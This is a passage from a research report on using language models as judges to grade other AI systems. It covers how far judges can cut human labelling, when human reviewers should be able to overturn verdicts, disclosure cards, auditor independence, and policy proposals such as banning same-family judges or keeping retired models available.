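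Under these conditions $r^2$ can't exceed one half, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge, however many judge scores it buys.

For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, of which people would fail 100. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time makes 100 errors. At best, it catches all 100 failures and wrongly flags 100 other answers. This gives an $r^2$ of 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. At worst, the judge passes every answer, which still gives 90% agreement but saves no labels.

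A better model fails less often, so a judge must be more accurate to pick out its failures. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model under test, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version of the limit for judges that give probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, but this version covers only the weighted correction.

Actual savings were often smaller than the limit. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as the judge, each human label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when the model being judged was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, a label was worth almost two for some models but never reached two. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer increased the savings, but a label was still worth less than two when the model being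 judged was about as strong as Llama 3.1 405B or stronger.

The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering. The judges in the cybersecurity audit, for example, were given the correct answers. But someone has to write the answer key or a detailed rubric, so part of the human work moves from grading to preparation. A specialised judge with plenty of training data can also be more accurate than the model it grades, and a strong general model can save more labels when it grades a weak one. Sampling some kinds of items more heavily than others may also help, but in the experiments by Dorner and colleagues it rarely raised the saving above a factor of two for leading models.

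### Testing the strongest models

A new model that outperforms every available judge is the hardest case. If a precise score would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge, it will take at least 500 with one. These labels are likely to be expensive, because few people can grade answers at the limit of the model's ability. A judge's bias may also differ from one model to the next, so evaluators can't necessarily reuse the correction for it from an earlier model. If each of the 20 systems on a leaderboard needs its own 100 labels, the total is 2,000.

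The limit applies equally to proprietary and open-weight judges. But a company with an unreleased model stronger than its public ones could use it to evaluate them and save more labels than outsiders can. Outside evaluators would have to pay for more human labelling to reach the same precision, or accept the company's own figures.

A modest saving in human labelling can be enough when comparing ordinary products. At Amazon, Divekar combined 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, with 8,400 judge verdicts to rank three versions of a search system. The judge's uncorrected scores could not separate the versions because the judge overrated them all by similar amounts. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking, and the winning version increased daily sales by about 4%.

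### Sending people where the judge is weak

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around and asks how many human ratings a study should plan for. In the first stage of Kim's design, a judge rates all $N$ items. In the second, people rate a sample. To match the precision of $n^*$ human ratings, a study needs

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-r^2)}{1 - r^2\,n^*/N}$$

With an $r^2$ of 0.7 between judge and human ratings, matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 items, or 93 if it rates 400. At least 60 human ratings are needed no matter how many items the judge rates.

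The design can also send some kinds of items to human review more often than others. Kim cites a study in which agreement (kappa) between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. A few human ratings are enough to correct the judge where it predicts them well, so people can spend more of their time on the items where it predicts badly. If the groups are otherwise alike, the best sampling rate for each is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

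In Kim's example, the judge rates two groups of 500 items, one it predicts well ($r^2$ = 0.8) and one it predicts poorly (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Kim compares this with a plan that needs 195, but that plan has people rate mostly items the judge already predicts well. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings, so using different rates saves about 7%. Across the cases Kim examined, this saving was at most 12.9%, and barely 2% when the judge's accuracy differed only moderately between groups.

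Kim's design gives every item a known chance of human review and weights each human rating by the inverse of that chance. These ratings can then correct the judge's average even if the judge's confidence is misplaced, whereas escalation misses the judge's confident errors.

The main risk is planning with an $r^2$ that is too high. If a small pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings give the precision of about 126 human ratings instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value of $r^2$.

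### Certifying that failures are rare enough

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know only whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for this. People label a small sample, which gives estimates of the share of real failures that the judge flags ($t$) and the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags ($f$). If the limit on real failures is $\alpha$, a model exactly at the limit will have a share

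$$\alpha' = f + (t - f)\,\alpha$$

of its answers flagged by the judge. The test then lowers this pass mark to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

Suppose the limit on a model's failure rate is 10% and people label 400 answers. They find 20 failures, of which the judge flagged 14, and 380 acceptable answers, of which it flagged eight. At those rates, the judge would flag only about 8.9% of answers from a model that fails 10% of the time, so anyone who treated the flagged share as the failure rate would certify that model. If the judge also scores 10,000 unlabelled answers, certifying a model only when the judge flags less than about 6.8% of them keeps the risk of certifying a model at the limit to roughly 5%.

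Adding the judge doesn't always improve the test. According to the condition that Feng and colleagues derive, the 400 human labels alone would be more likely to correctly certify a model with a true failure rate of 5%. At the same false alarm rate, the judge would have to catch about 90% of failures, rather than 70%, before it helped.

In most of their experiments, prediction-powered methods were also more likely to certify a good model. Chen and colleagues prove that the corrected average is more precise than an estimate based on the judge's two error rates. Estimating $t$ and $f$ has the advantage of showing whether the judge misses failures or raises false alarms, so an evaluator can choose another judge or rewrite the prompt. The method is less reliable when failures are very rare or when people disagree about what counts as a failure.

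### When several ratings are defensible

All these methods treat the human label as correct. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine items that one person could reasonably rate in more than one way, perhaps because the instructions are vague or context is missing.

Suppose 100 people rate an online comment. Forty consider it harmless, 30 consider it toxic, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If they must choose one answer and the undecided all pick "harmless", the comment is harmless by 70 votes to 30. If the undecided all pick "toxic", it is toxic by 60 to 40. The label treated as correct can therefore change without anyone changing their opinion. A judge that resolves such cases differently from the raters will seem inaccurate, even if it marks the same answers as reasonable.

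Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by agreement with single labels performed up to 30% worse in use than judges chosen by comparing all the ratings that people and models considered reasonable. On the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first by the fuller comparison but seventh by agreement with single labels. These results depend partly on assumptions, because the datasets recorded only one choice per person and the researchers had to model which other ratings people would have accepted. The more often they assumed people would accept more than one rating, the worse the single-label method did.

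*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a similar problem in ratings of code summaries and descriptions of code changes. When human raters disagreed, comparing judges with a single pooled label often made the judges appear to match or surpass them.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they consider reasonable. For datasets where raters have already given single choices, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both a single choice and all reasonable answers for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit. These changes also matter for the corrected estimate, because it adjusts the judge's average to match the human labels, including any arbitrary choices the rating form forced on raters.

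### Which verdicts a person should be able to overturn

Correcting an average does not correct individual verdicts. In the first example, the judge's verdict differed from the human label on 24 of the 200 labelled answers. That suggests about 1,200 wrong verdicts among the 10,000, with roughly 850 bad answers passed and 350 good ones failed. The corrected pass rate accounts for these errors but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, which matters when a verdict decides whether a patient sees an answer or a company signs a contract.

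Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a judge should be an adviser whose verdict is only one input to a decision. The argument draws on months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts to score better with a judge. In such a system, a judge's mistake can alter every later version as well as one score. Several of the failures show where a person would need the power to intervene:

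| What the system got wrong | What happened | What a person should be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Which fault matters most | An agent found a forbidden three-year contract term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon | The verdict on that contract |
| How dangerous a defect is | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to code that would eventually run out of memory and crash, while an expert gave it 1 | The score and any approval based on it |
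| The reference label | A data error marked a faulty agreement as compliant, and the system deleted correct tax rules to match | The label and the changes that followed from it |
| Which version to adopt | A prompt with no scoring rubric won because the software replaced its missing scores with 3s | The choice of version |

Wahi gives the final say to mechanical checks rather than people. A program, for example, rejects any new prompt that breaks the required output format, and no model can overrule it. Such checks are cheap and work for faults that a program can detect. But Wahi lists the judge's mistakes about which fault matters most as a problem with no mechanical solution, and it was a human audit that found the prompt that lacked a rubric.

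Mechanical checks can also be wrong. One of Wahi's checks marked correct quotations from contracts as failures when they left out standard wording. A person therefore needs to be able to overrule the checks as well as the judge, preferably by correcting a bad rule for every case rather than waiving it for one. The evidence comes from one author's work with a single model family, mostly on small test sets, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

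Letting people overturn a judge's verdicts is of little use if they routinely approve them. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that showing reviewers a proposed verdict can anchor them to it. In consequential cases, reviewers should see the original item and record their own view before seeing the judge's verdict, as in a specialist audit. They also need enough time to disagree, and their decision must take effect without approval from the judge's owner or the developer of the system under test.

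Evaluators should keep these reviews separate from the random sample that corrects the average. People are more likely to appeal when a judge rejects good work than when it passes bad work, so a correction based on appeals would make the judge look harsher than it is.

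## Proposals for disclosing and regulating the use of judges

Readers can weigh a judge's verdicts only if they know which model gave them and how the researchers checked it. Many papers leave this out. Some call the judge "ChatGPT" without giving the version, and others omit its settings or part of the prompt. Under the mildest proposals, researchers would disclose such details. Stronger proposals would restrict which judges evaluators may use, or make companies keep old models available.

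### LLJ Cards

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose a standard set of questions for anyone who uses an LLM as a judge, or "LLJ". The researchers work at McGill University, Concordia University and the Montreal institute Mila, and three of them also wrote *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They modelled the cards on similar forms for documenting datasets and AI models. The 45 questions fall on five cards:

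- Context: what the judge is for, who will use the results and who is paying.
- Evaluation Criteria: what the judge should measure, and whose values the criteria reflect.
- Prototyping: which models and prompts the researchers tried, and how they tested them.
- Pipeline: the final model, prompt, scoring method and cost.
- Evaluation: how well the final scores hold up, their limitations and the harm that wrong results could cause.

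The table shows part of a completed set for RefundBench, an invented benchmark that ranks ten chatbots on 600 customer complaints in English and Spanish. The answers are also invented, but the changes to OpenAI's chat-latest alias are real.

| Question | RefundBench's answer | What a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use, including funding (7) | Academic study with API credits from OpenAI | The researchers depend on a company whose chatbot they rank |
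| Model family, version and access date (32) | OpenAI, chat-latest, 25 May to 5 July 2026 | OpenAI changed the model behind this alias in June, so different answers may have had different judges |
| Proprietary? Open alternative? (33) | Yes; none | OpenAI changed the alias again in August and October, so nobody can use it to repeat the judging |
| API cost (34) | $60, at about 1 cent per call | This pays for 6,000 calls, one per answer, so the researchers didn't repeat any verdicts |
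| Validation (24–25 and 38–41) | 85% agreement with one person on 100 English answers | Nobody checked the Spanish verdicts, and raw agreement can flatter a poor judge |
| Dynamic evaluation? If yes, plans for upkeep or retirement (42) | No | Nothing about what happens when the judge disappears |

The last answer shows a gap in the form. Chehbouni and colleagues ask about maintenance and retirement only for "dynamic" evaluations, such as a judge that monitors a product in use. If a benchmark has fixed questions, its developers can truthfully answer "no", yet MT-Bench and AlpacaEval had fixed questions and their judges still became unavailable.

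None of the 45 questions covers whether the judge and a tested system belong to the same model family. A reader can work this out by comparing the judge's name with the list of contestants, but can't tell how much it affects the results. Cards for ProactBench and the large cybersecurity audit would both have shown that GPT-5.4 was judging an OpenAI model, but outside judges changed the winner on ProactBench and barely changed the scores in the cybersecurity audit. A card would be more useful if it also included how the scores change under a judge from another family. The published cards don't include this question, which is an option considered in this report.

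The paper doesn't report a trial of the cards, so it is unclear whether filling them out leads researchers to choose or test judges more carefully. Researchers also can't disclose what they don't know, such as an unannounced change to a model that keeps the same name.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander want audits to report how independent the auditor is. Their protocol covers AI agents, both as the systems under audit and as auditors, and gives three grades from 0 to 3:

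- The principal grade depends on who controls and pays the auditor.
- The substrate grade depends on which technical components the auditor shares with the system it is checking, such as the model, safety filters or hosting.
- The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a regulator's own auditor would get a 0 for using the tested company's model on that company's unverified records.

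The substrate grade is the one that matters most for judge models. To show its effect, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often an auditor would catch a fault that the audited system had missed. They assume that each of the two misses 10% of faults overall, and that a share $\beta$ of these misses has a cause common to both. The chance of catching the fault is then

$$c = (1-\beta)(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.1\,(1-\beta)}{1-0.1\,\beta}$$

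where $q$ is the chance that the auditor misses a fault for reasons of its own.

| Substrate grade | What the auditor shares with the system it checks | Assumed $\beta$ | Missed faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same model family and version, prompts, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% |
| 1 | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but a different model version | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 50.9% |
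| 3 | No trained component, with a fixed program or models from several companies doing the checks | 0.05 | 85.9% |

It isn't entirely clear what grade a judge from the tested model's family would get. Under the definitions in the table, GPT-5.4 could get a 1 for judging GPT-5.5 because the versions differ, but the paper's worked examples give a 0 to any auditor from the same family. Either grade is below the 2 that the paper provisionally suggests for high-risk uses.

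The percentages come from assumptions, not from tests of real audits. Only the 0.46 is based on data on AI judges, from Kohli's panel of nine. The same panel gives some reason to doubt the 0.90, because judges from the same company made errors only slightly more alike than judges from different companies. However, two judges from one company may be less alike than two copies of one model. Self-preference is a separate reason to use an outside judge, because a judge can favour its own family even if its other errors are independent.

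Another rule, which could greatly affect proprietary judges, caps the substrate grade at 1 if either side withholds information about its components. Under a strict reading, Claude could get no more than a 1 when judging a GPT model unless both companies disclosed details such as their safety filters. A more lenient reading would require only details that an outside evaluator can confirm, but then two models could share training data without anyone knowing.

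### Official guidance and law

Official texts deal more with checking judges than with who owns them. In the United States, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Its use is voluntary, and the comment period ended on 31 March.

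The clearest official advice on judge models comes from a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It first published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, as reported in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Fuller guidance followed in July, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to:

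- check the judge against human judgments on a representative sample;
- consider whether a rule-based program could do the grading instead;
- keep the judge's logs and record the model version, provider, prompts and settings.

Under the guidance, using several judges or correcting the scores with human labels is optional. It refers readers to the NIST draft for more detail on scoring. The guidance has no legal force and no rule about the judge's owner or model family, so an evaluator could follow all of it while using the tested company's own model as the judge.

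The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the Code is binding, and companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

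Two reporting duties in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) would cover judge models, although neither mentions them explicitly. Companies must describe how they use a model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". They must also explain how they scored their safety evaluations and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. A company that grades a new model with one of its older ones should therefore have to disclose this. But the disclosure goes to the EU's AI Office, so outside researchers may never see it.

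According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. In its glossary, the European Commission defines independence as freedom from the company's money, management and control. This definition covers people and organisations but not the models they use, so an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would still qualify if it used GPT-5.4 to judge GPT-5.5. The glossary also lists publicly available APIs among the ways to show that others can reproduce an evaluation, but AlpacaEval's judge was available through a public API until OpenAI shut it down.

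Ghanem and Al-Bander find a similar gap in the UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026. The toolkit recommends testing by people independent of the project team, but doesn't address whether the testers' tools use the same model as the system they test.

### Requiring a judge from another family

Disclosure is the least burdensome measure and mainly takes researchers' time. Chehbouni and colleagues offer their cards as guidance, but a conference could require a short version for publication. The best objection is that researchers could disclose a conflict of interest and still publish the ranking.

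A stricter rule would bar evaluators from using a judge from the same model family as the model being tested. The MedJUDGE framework for healthcare already recommends avoiding such judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest adding a minimum substrate grade to New York City's Local Law 144, which has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

Evaluators would pay for rescoring with one outside judge, but the cost need not be high. At 1 cent per call, rescoring 1,000 answers from each of 20 systems would cost $200. Checking the outside judge against human ratings would probably cost more.

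The best objection to barring judges from scoring models in their own family is that a leaderboard may include models from every company that makes a good judge. Each of those models would then need a different set of judges, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises using the same graders for every model. ProactBench shows how the rule could work. When each model's score is the average from judges outside its family, Qwen3.5-397B leads GPT-5.5 by 63.8 to 61.8, although that gap is within the margin of error. The method is fair there because the three judges were about equally harsh on average. If Kimi K2.6 had marked every answer six points lower, Kimi would have been the only one of the judges' own models whose score did not fall.

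"Family" is also hard to define in a rule. A definition based on ownership would put Prometheus outside OpenAI's family, even though it was trained to judge using GPT-4's feedback.

### Guaranteed access to old snapshots

Another option is a law or contract requiring companies to keep retired model snapshots available to evaluators for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The European Commission's Code gives outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market so that they can test it, but does not guarantee access to an older model that they need as a judge.

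The model's owner would pay, at least at first, and could pass the cost on to customers. Running an old snapshot all year on a server like the eight-GPU one in the earlier example, at $40 an hour, would cost about $350,000. Running it for one week every three months would cost about $27,000 and still let benchmark maintainers add new chatbots in batches. These figures leave out staff and security, and a large proprietary model may need more hardware.

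The strongest objection to a duty to keep models available is that, if it applied only to dated snapshots, companies would have an incentive to avoid it by selling access only through aliases. Researchers would then be worse off than they are now. A rule would therefore have to cover every version a company sells. Even then, a model's verdicts could change if its owner updated the software around it. Owners would also need to be able to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, and that exception could become broad enough to make the rule ineffective.

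### Publicly funded judges

Governments could also pay for an open-weight judge, keep its files and software fixed, and let researchers use it for free. None of the official texts above proposes such a service. NIST already does some related work. It is developing open-source tools that use a judge model to check each claim an AI agent makes against the source it cites, according to slides from NIST (2026). It has also launched a programme called AITE to test AI models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

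Taxpayers would pay about $400,000, before staff costs, for the same eight-GPU server and 10,000 human labels a year at $5 each. At five calls a second, the server could handle up to 158 million calls a year, enough for more than 260 evaluations of 600,000 calls each. Researchers who can't afford repeated runs with a proprietary judge would benefit most.

The best objection is that one free, official judge could concentrate evaluative power even more than GPT-4 did. Developers would have a strong reason to tune their models to it, and its standard, which would come from a government and the company that trained the judge, might not be neutral. NIST describes its part in the international network as promoting technical practices that "reflect American values", which other countries may not want built into a shared judge.

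Governments could avoid much of this by paying for human labels instead of a judge. Researchers could use the labels to test any judge, including a replacement for a retired one. The labels would have to cover new questions and recent models each year, and in fields like medicine they would cost far more than $5 each.
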